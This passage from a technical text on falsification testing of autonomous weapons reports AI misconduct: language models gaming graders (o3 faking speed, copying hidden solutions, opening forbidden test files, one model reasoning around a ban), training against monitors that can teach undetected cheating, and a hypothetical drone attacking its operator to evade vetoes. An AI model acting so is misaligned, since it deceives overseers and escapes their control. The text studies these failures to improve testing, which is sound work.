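3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor's margin first fell below the threshold. Simulate the rest of the copy with new random errors.
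4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, and multiply the fractions that survived each round.

If each round discards half of 1,000 runs, reaching a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 13 rounds. The search then requires 1,000 full runs and about 6,500 partial ones, which is enough to estimate the probability. Running 10,000 random tests would produce only about one failure.

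Innes and Ramamoorthy tested a simulated car that had to change lanes on a motorway. They report that the method gave better estimates from fewer simulations than random sampling or importance sampling, which simulates rare disturbances more often and then corrects for it. The method also converges to the correct probability as N grows, a guarantee that importance sampling lacks when it has to learn which disturbances to favour.

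Two features of the study limit its use for testing weapons. Its traffic rules had numerical margins, but when a failure is either present or absent, all 1,000 runs may have a margin of 1, and then there is no safest half to discard. The simulator also replaced the sensors and the detector with a statistical model of their errors, trained on real sensor data, instead of producing camera images. If the training data for such a model include no case of a detector mistaking a bus for a launcher, the simulated weapon will hardly ever make that mistake.

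When a requirement has no numerical margin, testers can score a run by how much of the formula it has completed. Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*, compile a requirement into a small program that follows each run and makes such scores possible. In the bus example, a run would score 2 out of 4 if a bus is inside the area and dust has hidden its windows. Someone still has to write the four conditions into the formula first.

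### Adding hints to the reward

The distance term that AST usually relies on is a poor predictor of a wrong engagement, because a weapon may fly directly over a bus and ignore it, or select one as a target from four kilometres away.

A forecast of danger can be a better hint. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that ranks simulated driving situations by predicted risk and searches the riskiest first. Across two driving systems, it found failures at a rate 129% higher than random search and 38% higher than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor. It was also more efficient than a version that ranked situations by proximity alone. The gain over random search was 37% for one system and 187% for the other, so testers cannot assume that a weapon would show a similar gain.

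People can also supply the hint. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, had people label moments from simulated motorway runs as dangerous or not, and trained a classifier on the labels. AST then steered the eight vehicles nearest the tested car, with a reward from the classifier at each step. When the classifier's confidence was low, the reward depended more on the distance to the car ahead.

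They measured the share of time steps at which the car broke Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. In one of two starting situations, the median share across the failures found was 21% with the distance reward and 32% with the labels. This share measures how badly the car drove before each crash, not how many crashes the search found.

For a weapon, officers could label moments such as "has selected a vehicle it has seen from only one side". Labelling a few thousand moments takes hours, but the search can then score millions of moments without the officers' help. Officers can only label dangers they recognise, so the labels would not guide the search towards detector failures whose causes people cannot see.

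### Learning from the end of a run

Tree search can work without a reward at every step. It treats a run as a series of choices, tries different branches, and returns more often to branches that ended well while still testing ones it has tried less.

Moss and colleagues used it on software that predicts an aircraft's path from a complete flight plan. The software gives no feedback partway through, so the search received its whole reward at the end. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its angle and radius. Each method had 5,000 runs:

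| Method | Failures found | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling to the best runs | 24 | 249 |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

The late reward included a miss distance, so the experiment does not show that a reward recording only whether a failure occurred would have been enough. The 4,394 failures also do not represent that many separate defects, because many came from two identical or nearly identical waypoints in a row, and some failures differed only slightly from one another.

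Koren and Kochenderfer removed the distance term. In their simulation, a car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while the search controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's measurements. They compared deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, with tree search and Go-Explore. Go-Explore keeps a pool of points that earlier runs reached, picks one, replays the inputs that led to it, and explores from there.

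| Version | Distance term | Time steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | Failure found | Failure found | Failure found |
| Medium | No | 50 | None | Failure found | Failure found |
| Hard | No | 100 | None | None | Failure found |

The easy version also placed the pedestrian nearer the car's lane, so that average behaviour led to a collision. The table therefore cannot show how much of the neural network's difficulty came from losing the distance term. The medium and hard versions make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the number and length of their time steps. In the medium version, tree search found likelier failures than Go-Explore did.

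Go-Explore is a form of staged search that doesn't require anyone to define the stages in advance. It also works with simulators that cannot save their state, because it can return to an earlier state by replaying the inputs that led there. Replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same run, so testers must check that the weapon's software is deterministic.

*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) combines tree search with a margin. It divides a run into time intervals and each input into ranges. The tree search chooses a range for each interval, and an ordinary optimiser then looks for the lowest margin inside those ranges. This keeps the optimiser from getting stuck in the first promising region. In benchmarks from the car industry, the method improved the search mainly for rare counterexamples. Where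 the margin is flat, the inner optimiser has no slope to follow, and the method amounts to structured random sampling.

### Causal guidance

Some failures require an unbroken series of events. Suppose a weapon attacks after its detector has classified an object as a launcher in six images in a row, and any other classification resets the count to zero. If the detector mistakes a bus in poor light for a launcher in one image in five, the probability of six such mistakes in a row is 0.2⁶, or one in 15,625.

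The count after the sixth image is a misleading margin. If the detector is wrong five times and right the sixth time, the final count is zero, the same as if it had never been wrong. The count therefore doesn't reflect the search's progress on the first five images until the search also causes an error on the sixth.

Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, use a counter of this kind as their main example. They also give the search the intermediate conditions, such as "the count has reached three after three images", and link these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less probable. The network encodes that the count cannot reach four unless it has already reached three, which steers the search towards getting the early images right. Their experiments supported the idea, but they call the results preliminary and leave general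 methods of building the network to later work.

To draw this network, a tester needs to know that the weapon counts images. Makers can disclose such a rule without handing over their code.

### When one signal steers the search

Suppose testers give the bus requirement a numerical form. Whenever a bus is within 50 metres of the weapon's aim point, the software's confidence that the bus is a launcher must stay below 0.8:

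□(d < 50 → conf < 0.8)

A run satisfies this at any moment when either the distance is large enough or the confidence is low enough, so the search uses the larger of the two margins. If the bus is 3,050 metres from the aim point and the confidence is 0.6, the margins are 3,000 and 0.2, so the search uses 3,000. Dust that raises the confidence to 0.79 does not change that number, but moving the bus one metre closer lowers it to 2,999. The search therefore adjusts the bus's position rather than the dust until the bus is almost within 50 metres.

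If the two conditions were joined by "and", the smaller margin would count, so confidence alone would guide the search until the distance came within 20 centimetres of its limit. In both cases one signal guides the whole search, and the units determine which one.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 times a minute. The engine margin runs into thousands and the speed margin into tens, and measuring engine speed in turns per hour would make the imbalance sixty times worse. They note that most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger must be followed by a response. Most requirements for weapons have the same form.

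The simplest remedy is to rescale the signals, as with the two aircraft. AST needs rescaling too, because its reward adds a distance to the logarithm of a probability. Moss and colleagues took the logarithm of their miss distance relative to the failure threshold and multiplied it by 100 to keep the likelihood term from dominating.

Zhang and colleagues do not combine the numbers. They treat the two parts of the formula as slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. In each round the algorithm chooses one part and tries to lower its margin. The payout is the size of the drop relative to margins already seen for that part, so the units cancel out. An "or" fails only when both parts fail at the same moment, so the algorithm can restrict its measurement of one part to moments when the other has already failed.

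In benchmarks, changing the units barely affected the bandit method's performance. The method also did better than Breach, a leading falsification tool, on problems where scale mattered little. But if one part of the formula is the label "civilian", the bandit never gets a reward for working on that part, and only learns to avoid it.

Another approach changes how margins combine, as Akazaki and Hasuo did by averaging them over time. Eddeland and colleagues tested additive margins, in which both parts of a formula contribute. If two satisfied conditions joined by "and" have margins x and y, the joint margin is 1/(1/x + 1/y):

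| Margins of the two conditions | Ordinary margin | Additive margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 20 | 14.3 |
| 30 and 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 3,000 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19999 |
| 1,000 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19996 |

In the first two rows, the additive margin changes while the ordinary one does not. In the last two, the change is too small to guide the search, so adding margins does not solve the scale problem. Eddeland and colleagues found that neither kind of margin was always better, and that the better choice depended on both the system and the requirement.

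### The weapon's own confidence as a margin

A detector's confidence score looks like the number that the bus requirement lacks. Suppose the weapon attacks when its confidence that an object is a launcher reaches 0.9, and testers use 0.9 minus the score it gives to a bus:

| Scene | Confidence that the bus is a launcher | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Dusk | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Dusk with dust | 0.75 | 0.15 |
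| Dusk with dust and glare | 0.93 | −0.03 |

The detector's score can guide the search from a harmless run toward a wrong attack, but only if the weapon reports it. Testers who receive a sealed program see the attack but not the score that preceded it. A buyer could require the maker to log the score for every object. Testers could instead train their own detector as a substitute, though its mistakes may differ from the weapon's.

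The score may also have no slope leading to the most dangerous failures. Suppose the detector scores a certain type of bus at 0.05 from nearly every direction, but at 0.98 from a narrow range of angles where its roof rack resembles launch tubes. A search that follows the score will move toward dusk and dust, where the score rises slightly, and may never try the angles where the detector wrongly gives 0.98.

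The result is worse if testers treat low confidence in the weapon's detector as the danger signal, as they might with real flight video in which nobody has labelled the objects. If the detector classifies a bus as a launcher with 0.98 confidence, that moment then looks like one of the safest in the recording.

The confidence score can also describe the wrong object. If a bus takes over a launcher's identity number, as in the earlier bridge example, the weapon may attack the bus because of the launcher's old score, even though the bus scores 0.05 throughout. Testers should therefore use the simulator's label to decide whether a run failed, and use the confidence score only to choose which runs to vary.

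Du and Driggs-Campbell tested a related idea with driving software that estimated the value of each possible manoeuvre. They rewarded the search when it reached moments in which the best manoeuvre scored far above the average. The share of unsafe steps in the failures rose only slightly, much less than with human labels. They explain that a car boxed in by traffic at a safe distance looks critical because it has one good option, while a car about to crash whatever it does looks normal because its options are equally bad. This measure has the same weakness as a confidence score, because it comes from the software being tested.

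### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search can return failures that nobody can learn from. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) ran AST on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk to find 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car.

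A search for wrong engagements could also find failures that no weapon could avoid. If the search controls civilian traffic, it can send a car out from behind a wall one second before impact, too late for the weapon to steer away. Penalising unlikely events doesn't reliably prevent this, because one careless driver may be more likely than a series of sensor errors.

Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car was to blame. RSS classifies each response of the car as proper or improper, and they defined a new failure set:

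E_RSS = runs in E in which the improper share of time steps exceeds f_crit

Here E is the old failure set and f_crit is a limit the testers choose. They also replaced the distance term with the improper share, so a harmless run scored better the longer the car had behaved improperly.

They trained the search with each reward on a scene with one car and one pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. In a typical one, it slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the blame rule, every collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

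The definition guaranteed part of this result, since blameless collisions no longer counted as failures. The experiment also showed that the search could still find plenty of failures under the narrower definition. The researchers warn that the values they used in RSS, such as an instant reaction time for the car, affect which failures appear.

They dealt with repetition separately, by paying a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. In the scene with two cars, the 25 failures then divided as follows:

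| Cause | Ordinary reward | Bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The leading car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

Fifteen of the 25 were still the pedestrian's doing, and the researchers left combining the bonus with the blame rule to later work.

Their measure of difference compares paths on the ground, which would work poorly for a weapon. Two attacks on a bus from opposite directions may have the same cause, while two along the same path may have different causes, such as a missing entry on the no-strike list and a detector error. Testers could instead reward a search for finding attacks in which the weapon broke a different requirement beforehand.

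The decision requirement for target verification can serve as a weapon's blame rule. A hit on a civilian then counts as a failure only if the evidence was too weak or the weapon skipped a feasible check. For people who appear late, testers can compare how long they were visible with how long the weapon needs to turn away. The weapon in the earlier time budget needed 4.5 seconds, so hitting a car that had been in plain view for 12 seconds would count as a failure, but hitting one that appeared a second before impact would not.

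A rule that covers only the last seconds before impact can excuse too much. Suppose a weapon attacks a lorry beside a market at noon, and a shopper steps out of a doorway one second before impact. The weapon could not have avoided the shopper, so the rule excuses every such hit, but anyone who knew the market could have expected somebody to step out. Testers can also apply the rule to the decision to dive, and count the hits that it excuses. If a weapon makes 30 such hits in 1,000 simulated attacks near markets, a commander deciding whether to use it there needs that figure, even though the software was not at fault in any of them.

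## Optimising against an imperfect definition of failure

A search algorithm lowers whatever number its testers give it, whether or not a low number means what they hoped. The same problem arises in training AI systems. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure, and the system learns to earn the reward without doing what they wanted. Researchers call such a reward misspecified and the behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming.

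### Reward misspecification

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a stand-in reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes in a different order from the true objective. Suppose a traffic authority wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Nine cars are on a motorway and a tenth is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine drive at 30 and the average across all ten is 27. The reward is therefore higher when the tenth car stops, although that car never arrives.

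Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced this behaviour in a controlled experiment. They wrote nine stand-in rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game), trained programs on those rewards and scored the programs by the true objective. In the traffic simulation, small neural networks learned to merge by slowing the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their car on the slip road.

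The true score fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the programs passed a certain size, so a tester who extrapolated from smaller programs would have had no warning. The remaining four stand-in rewards did not lower the true score, so an imperfect reward does not always lead to bad behaviour.

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three types. Each has a counterpart among failure conditions for weapons:

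| Type | Traffic example | Weapon counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights on civilian deaths derived from how much the deaths vary between simulations |
| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of journey time | Carrying a rifle instead of being a fighter |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near the junction | A no-strike list that covers hospitals but not homes |

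In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some programs used a bug to halt the plane at the start while the clock kept running. This resembles a weapon passing a test vacuously because it never fires.

### Models that exploit their graders

Recent language models do this too, and some can explain what they are doing. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It submitted code that looked up the answer the scoring program had already calculated and interfered with the timing, so the code appeared almost infinitely fast. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

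METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of runs in one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in another set, possibly because the model could read the whole scoring program.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked beyond programming and tested models in eight settings. In one, a model handles customer complaints and must send each customer a link for rating its service. They measured how much more often it left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. Every model gamed the rules at least sometimes in most settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%.

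Models differ widely, however. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Exploitation rates also rose and then fell across model generations. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 runs that had passed coding and other tests. On one set of programming tasks, they found deliberate exploitation in 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% of those that its later model Fable 5 passed, and 11% of those that Fable 5.1 passed. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

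Most of these cases involved copying the official solution from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the recent drop to better model behaviour, because access to that history may have differed between test set-ups.

Exploitation can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, and the result depended on how METR counted those runs:

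| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. All three rows use the same model and tasks, yet the longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest. Testers of a weapon must also choose how to count a run that satisfies their formula in a way nobody intended.

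### Broad formulas, narrow formulas and retraining

In falsification, the weapon's software stays fixed and the search does the optimising. Reviewers see the false counterexamples that an over-inclusive formula produces and can correct the formula, but the failures that an under-inclusive formula misses are recorded as passes. If a search of 10,000 runs returns 40 counterexamples and 25 other runs contain a wrong attack that the formula does not cover, those 25 are among the 9,960 runs that nobody reviews.

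Searching for failures with an imperfect formula is only partly like reward hacking. The search pushes the simulation towards runs that the formula counts as failures, but nothing pushes the weapon towards failures that the formula misses. If the maker then retrains the weapon and rewards it for satisfying the same formula, the training can push the weapon towards those missed failures.

Suppose the formula counts only civilians hurt in the open, because its author was thinking of pedestrians. The weapon hunts military lorries, and training rewards it for each lorry and penalises it for each civilian the formula counts. It learns to wait until a lorry has left the crowded street and parked against a house:

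| In 1,000 simulated missions | Hurt in the open | Hurt indoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| After retraining | 5 | 60 | 65 |

By the formula, harm to civilians has fallen by 88%. In fact it has risen by 30%.

The weapon's software can exploit a flaw in the failure formula without understanding it. The programs that Pan and colleagues trained received only a numerical score, yet they learned to stop the car. A targeting program would be more like those programs than like o3, which could read the scoring code, so the results for language models are weak evidence about how a weapon would behave. Those results apply more directly if a maker uses a coding model to repair the weapon's software until the tests pass. Engineers can also cause the same problem without AI if they fix only the reported counterexamples.

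Punishing each discovered exploit may not solve the problem. METR warned in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggested closing the loophole in the scoring instead. In 2026 it said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

Testers can keep a second definition of failure out of training and use it only to check the trained weapon. In the example, a count of everyone hurt, indoors or out, would have exposed the change. Once the maker trains on that count too, it is no longer an independent check, and the testers need another.

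### The drone that attacked its operator

A story from 2023 shows how adding clauses one at a time can fail. US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision. According to PolitiFact, he said the drone responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. The National (2023) quotes him as saying that after the drone lost points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

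No such test took place. *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (Task & Purpose, 2023) reports that the Air Force called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". According to The War Zone, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the Air Force had never run the experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but its logic is easy to check with invented numbers.

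Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator would refuse four of them:

| What the drone does | Original reward | With 100 points off for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys, and destroys six sites | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, and destroys all ten | 100 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, and destroys all ten | 100 | 100 |

The penalty removes only one way for the weapon to cut off contact with the operator. If the weapon were also penalised for hitting the tower, it could still fly out of radio range.

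The clause that is missing concerns permission. If the drone gets points only for sites the operator has approved, it earns nothing by cutting the link, because no approvals arrive. The matching requirement is:

□(attack on i → approved(i))

Here i stands for any object, so the formula covers the operator, the tower and the four refused sites without naming them. The formula works only if the drone must wait for approval. If the drone may attack unless someone objects, it still gains by cutting the link.

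Even with this clause, a drone rewarded for approved strikes could learn to send the operator only the images most likely to win approval, much as a model might send the rating link only to friendly customers.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) provides evidence from real systems that a clause tends to be effective against the specific behaviour it names. The benchmark puts the official solutions and tests for 89 programming tasks in a folder, adds a note that the agent should not explore it, and records every access. When the task itself included no instruction against this, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts cut that to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on files containing solutions or tests cut it to zero.

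The explicit ban was less effective with other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the files in 16.3% of runs when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 executed the files and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading them.

Roth and colleagues consider the general instruction to be the realistic case, because designers usually do not know which loophole exists. People who write failure conditions are in the same position.

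### REBAR

Another response to missing clauses is to write many more. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a DARPA-funded benchmark for the ethical performance of autonomous systems. It starts from five principles that an advisory board recommended to the US Department of Defense in 2019, namely that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 key attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 observables that a program can check in a simulation log, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

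Each observable has a difficulty from 10 to 100 that depends on the scenario, not the drone. For detecting vehicles, a table gives separate ratings for the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, and the lowest of the four is the difficulty. The drone succeeds if its detector marks the vehicle with a confidence above 0.35 in at least half of the camera images with the vehicle in view. Its score is then the difficulty, adjusted by a few points for how far it exceeded the threshold.

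Higher up, the score of a behaviour or attribute is the lowest score among the parts that succeeded. Failed parts don't lower the score. They reduce a separate figure called confidence. Diller and colleagues illustrate this with three observables, of which the first two make up behaviour A and the third makes up behaviour B:

| | Observable 1 | Observable 2 | Observable 3 | Behaviour A | Behaviour B | Attribute | Confidence in the attribute |
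|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Failed | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 66% |

In the second run the drone fails the easiest task, and its score for the attribute rises from 30 to 50. Its average score over both runs is 40, with a confidence of 83.3%.

Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, so a reader of both figures can see what happened. Using the score alone is dangerous. A buyer who compared two drones by score would prefer one that always fails the first observable, and a maker who trained a drone on the score would reward it for failing easy tasks.

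The 66% confidence figure for the second run does not match the definition in the text. Diller and colleagues define confidence as the share of a node's direct parts that succeeded. Behaviours A and B both have scores, so by that definition the confidence in the attribute would be 100%. The 66% comes from counting the observables underneath.

Testers could avoid both problems by giving an attribute no score in any run where one of its observables fails, or by rejecting any drone below a minimum confidence before they look at scores.

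Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. They generated 215 scenarios by varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the density and closeness of civilians. The drone did well at detecting objects, telling civilians from enemy forces and completing its mission. But it did badly on one attribute, refraining from marking targets near bystanders. Its confidence on that attribute was low even in scenarios rated easy, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

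A test of mission success or recognition alone would have missed this. However, the finding comes from one drone with a simple search program, and some of the scenarios rated easy may have been hard in other respects, because a scenario's lowest rating sets its difficulty. Under the table for vehicles, for example, a flight in the thickest fog with no rain would rate 10, the easiest level.

Diller and colleagues say that writing the breakdown takes a lot of expert labour, and that simulation cannot measure some important things, such as whether a hardware kill switch works. Adding clauses also adds formulas that may be wrong.

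### Traces with known verdicts

Testers can check a failure condition the way programmers test software, by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. They write short traces by hand, have experts agree on the verdict for each, and run the checking program to see whether it gives the same verdicts.

Take the earlier hospital, which is 240 metres long and has a stand-off distance of 100 metres. Suppose it is 60 metres wide, and the checking program makes the mistake of measuring from its centre point:

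| Hand-made trace | Correct verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impact 90 m from the centre, straight out from the long side | Fail (60 m from the wall) | Fail |
| Impact 230 m from the centre, along the building's length | Pass (110 m from the wall) | Pass |
| Impact 170 m from the centre, along the building's length | Fail (50 m from the wall) | Pass |
| No impact, because the simulator crashed after two seconds | Not tested | Pass |

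The first two traces would not have revealed any fault. A useful set therefore includes two traces for each clause, one that breaks only that clause and one that narrowly satisfies it.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding models, uses similar safeguards. In one task the model writes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors cannot pass by running everything to the end. Whenever the task adds a requirement, the new test cases include some that the previous version fails. A model also gets no credit if fewer test cases run than planned. The same rules would suit weapons testing. Every new clause should come with a trace that the old formula misclassified, and a run that ends early should not count as a pass.

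Hand-made traces cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. They are good at catching errors in translating a rule into a formula, but are of little use when the rule itself leaves something out.

### Several reviewers

The correct verdicts have to come from people, and people disagree. To check their method, two of Luo and colleagues' authors separately judged 39 passing runs as legitimate or not, and agreed on 34, or 87%. That sounds high, but when nearly all the runs fall in one category, two reviewers agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is:

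κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 83%, so kappa was only about 0.25. The same reviewer was harsher in every disagreement, so testers who relied on only one reviewer would have got a different failure rate depending on which one they used.

Reviewers of weapon traces should work separately, without seeing the formula's verdict. When they disagree, testers can record the disagreement. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, uses a similar approach in its audit. People checked by hand every exploit attempt they counted and listed eleven borderline cases separately.

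Language models could read far more traces than lawyers can, but Richard and colleagues advise against certifying a system on the models' verdicts. In studies they reviewed, a model's verdict changed when researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Altering the written reasoning of the system under test, but not its actions, raised false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider the models better suited to sorting cases for people to examine.

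### Sampling the runs that passed

Reviewers have to read passed runs to find failures that a narrow formula misses. If they read 300 passed runs chosen at random and find no wrong attack, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passed runs contain one. This takes 150 hours of lawyers' time if three lawyers each spend ten minutes on every run. A clean sample is limited reassurance, because 10,000 passed runs could still include about 100 with a wrong attack.

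Reviewers do better if they also look where mistakes are likely. METR first inspected runs of o3 with suspiciously high scores. It then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating, and found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and had not produced high scores. Testers of a weapon could start with passed runs in which the simulator recorded any harm to a protected person, or in which a retrained weapon behaved very differently from its previous version.

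Comparing the results of two independent methods also gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. On one set of runs, METR looked for cheating by checking high scores and by having a language model read transcripts. The first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common, so METR knew of five. Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, would put the total at 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which suggests that both methods may have missed one case. With so few cases this is only an illustration, and the estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same kind of case.

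Testers can estimate how often reviewers miss failures in a similar way, by mixing runs with known wrong attacks in with the runs that passed. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, they probably miss around one in ten failures of that type. Roth and colleagues use planted shortcuts for the same reason, but note that their monitors record only the shortcuts they planted, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

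Different kinds of bad pass need different repairs. Luo and colleagues separate passes in which a model knowingly exploited the test from passes in which the test was simply too weak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checks for gaps in the tests and for tests that require something the task never stated. If a weapon hits a civilian and the run still passes under the formula, testers need to correct the formula first and then find out whether the weapon's software is also at fault.

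A corrected formula needs a fresh search as well as a replay of the run that exposed the gap. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, maintainers blocked the command a model had used to read hidden material, and replaying the old run confirmed that the command no longer worked. But another readable copy remained elsewhere, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed that copy, no model reached the material in further attempts. They repaired only three tasks this way, so the result shows that a replay can mislead but not how often.
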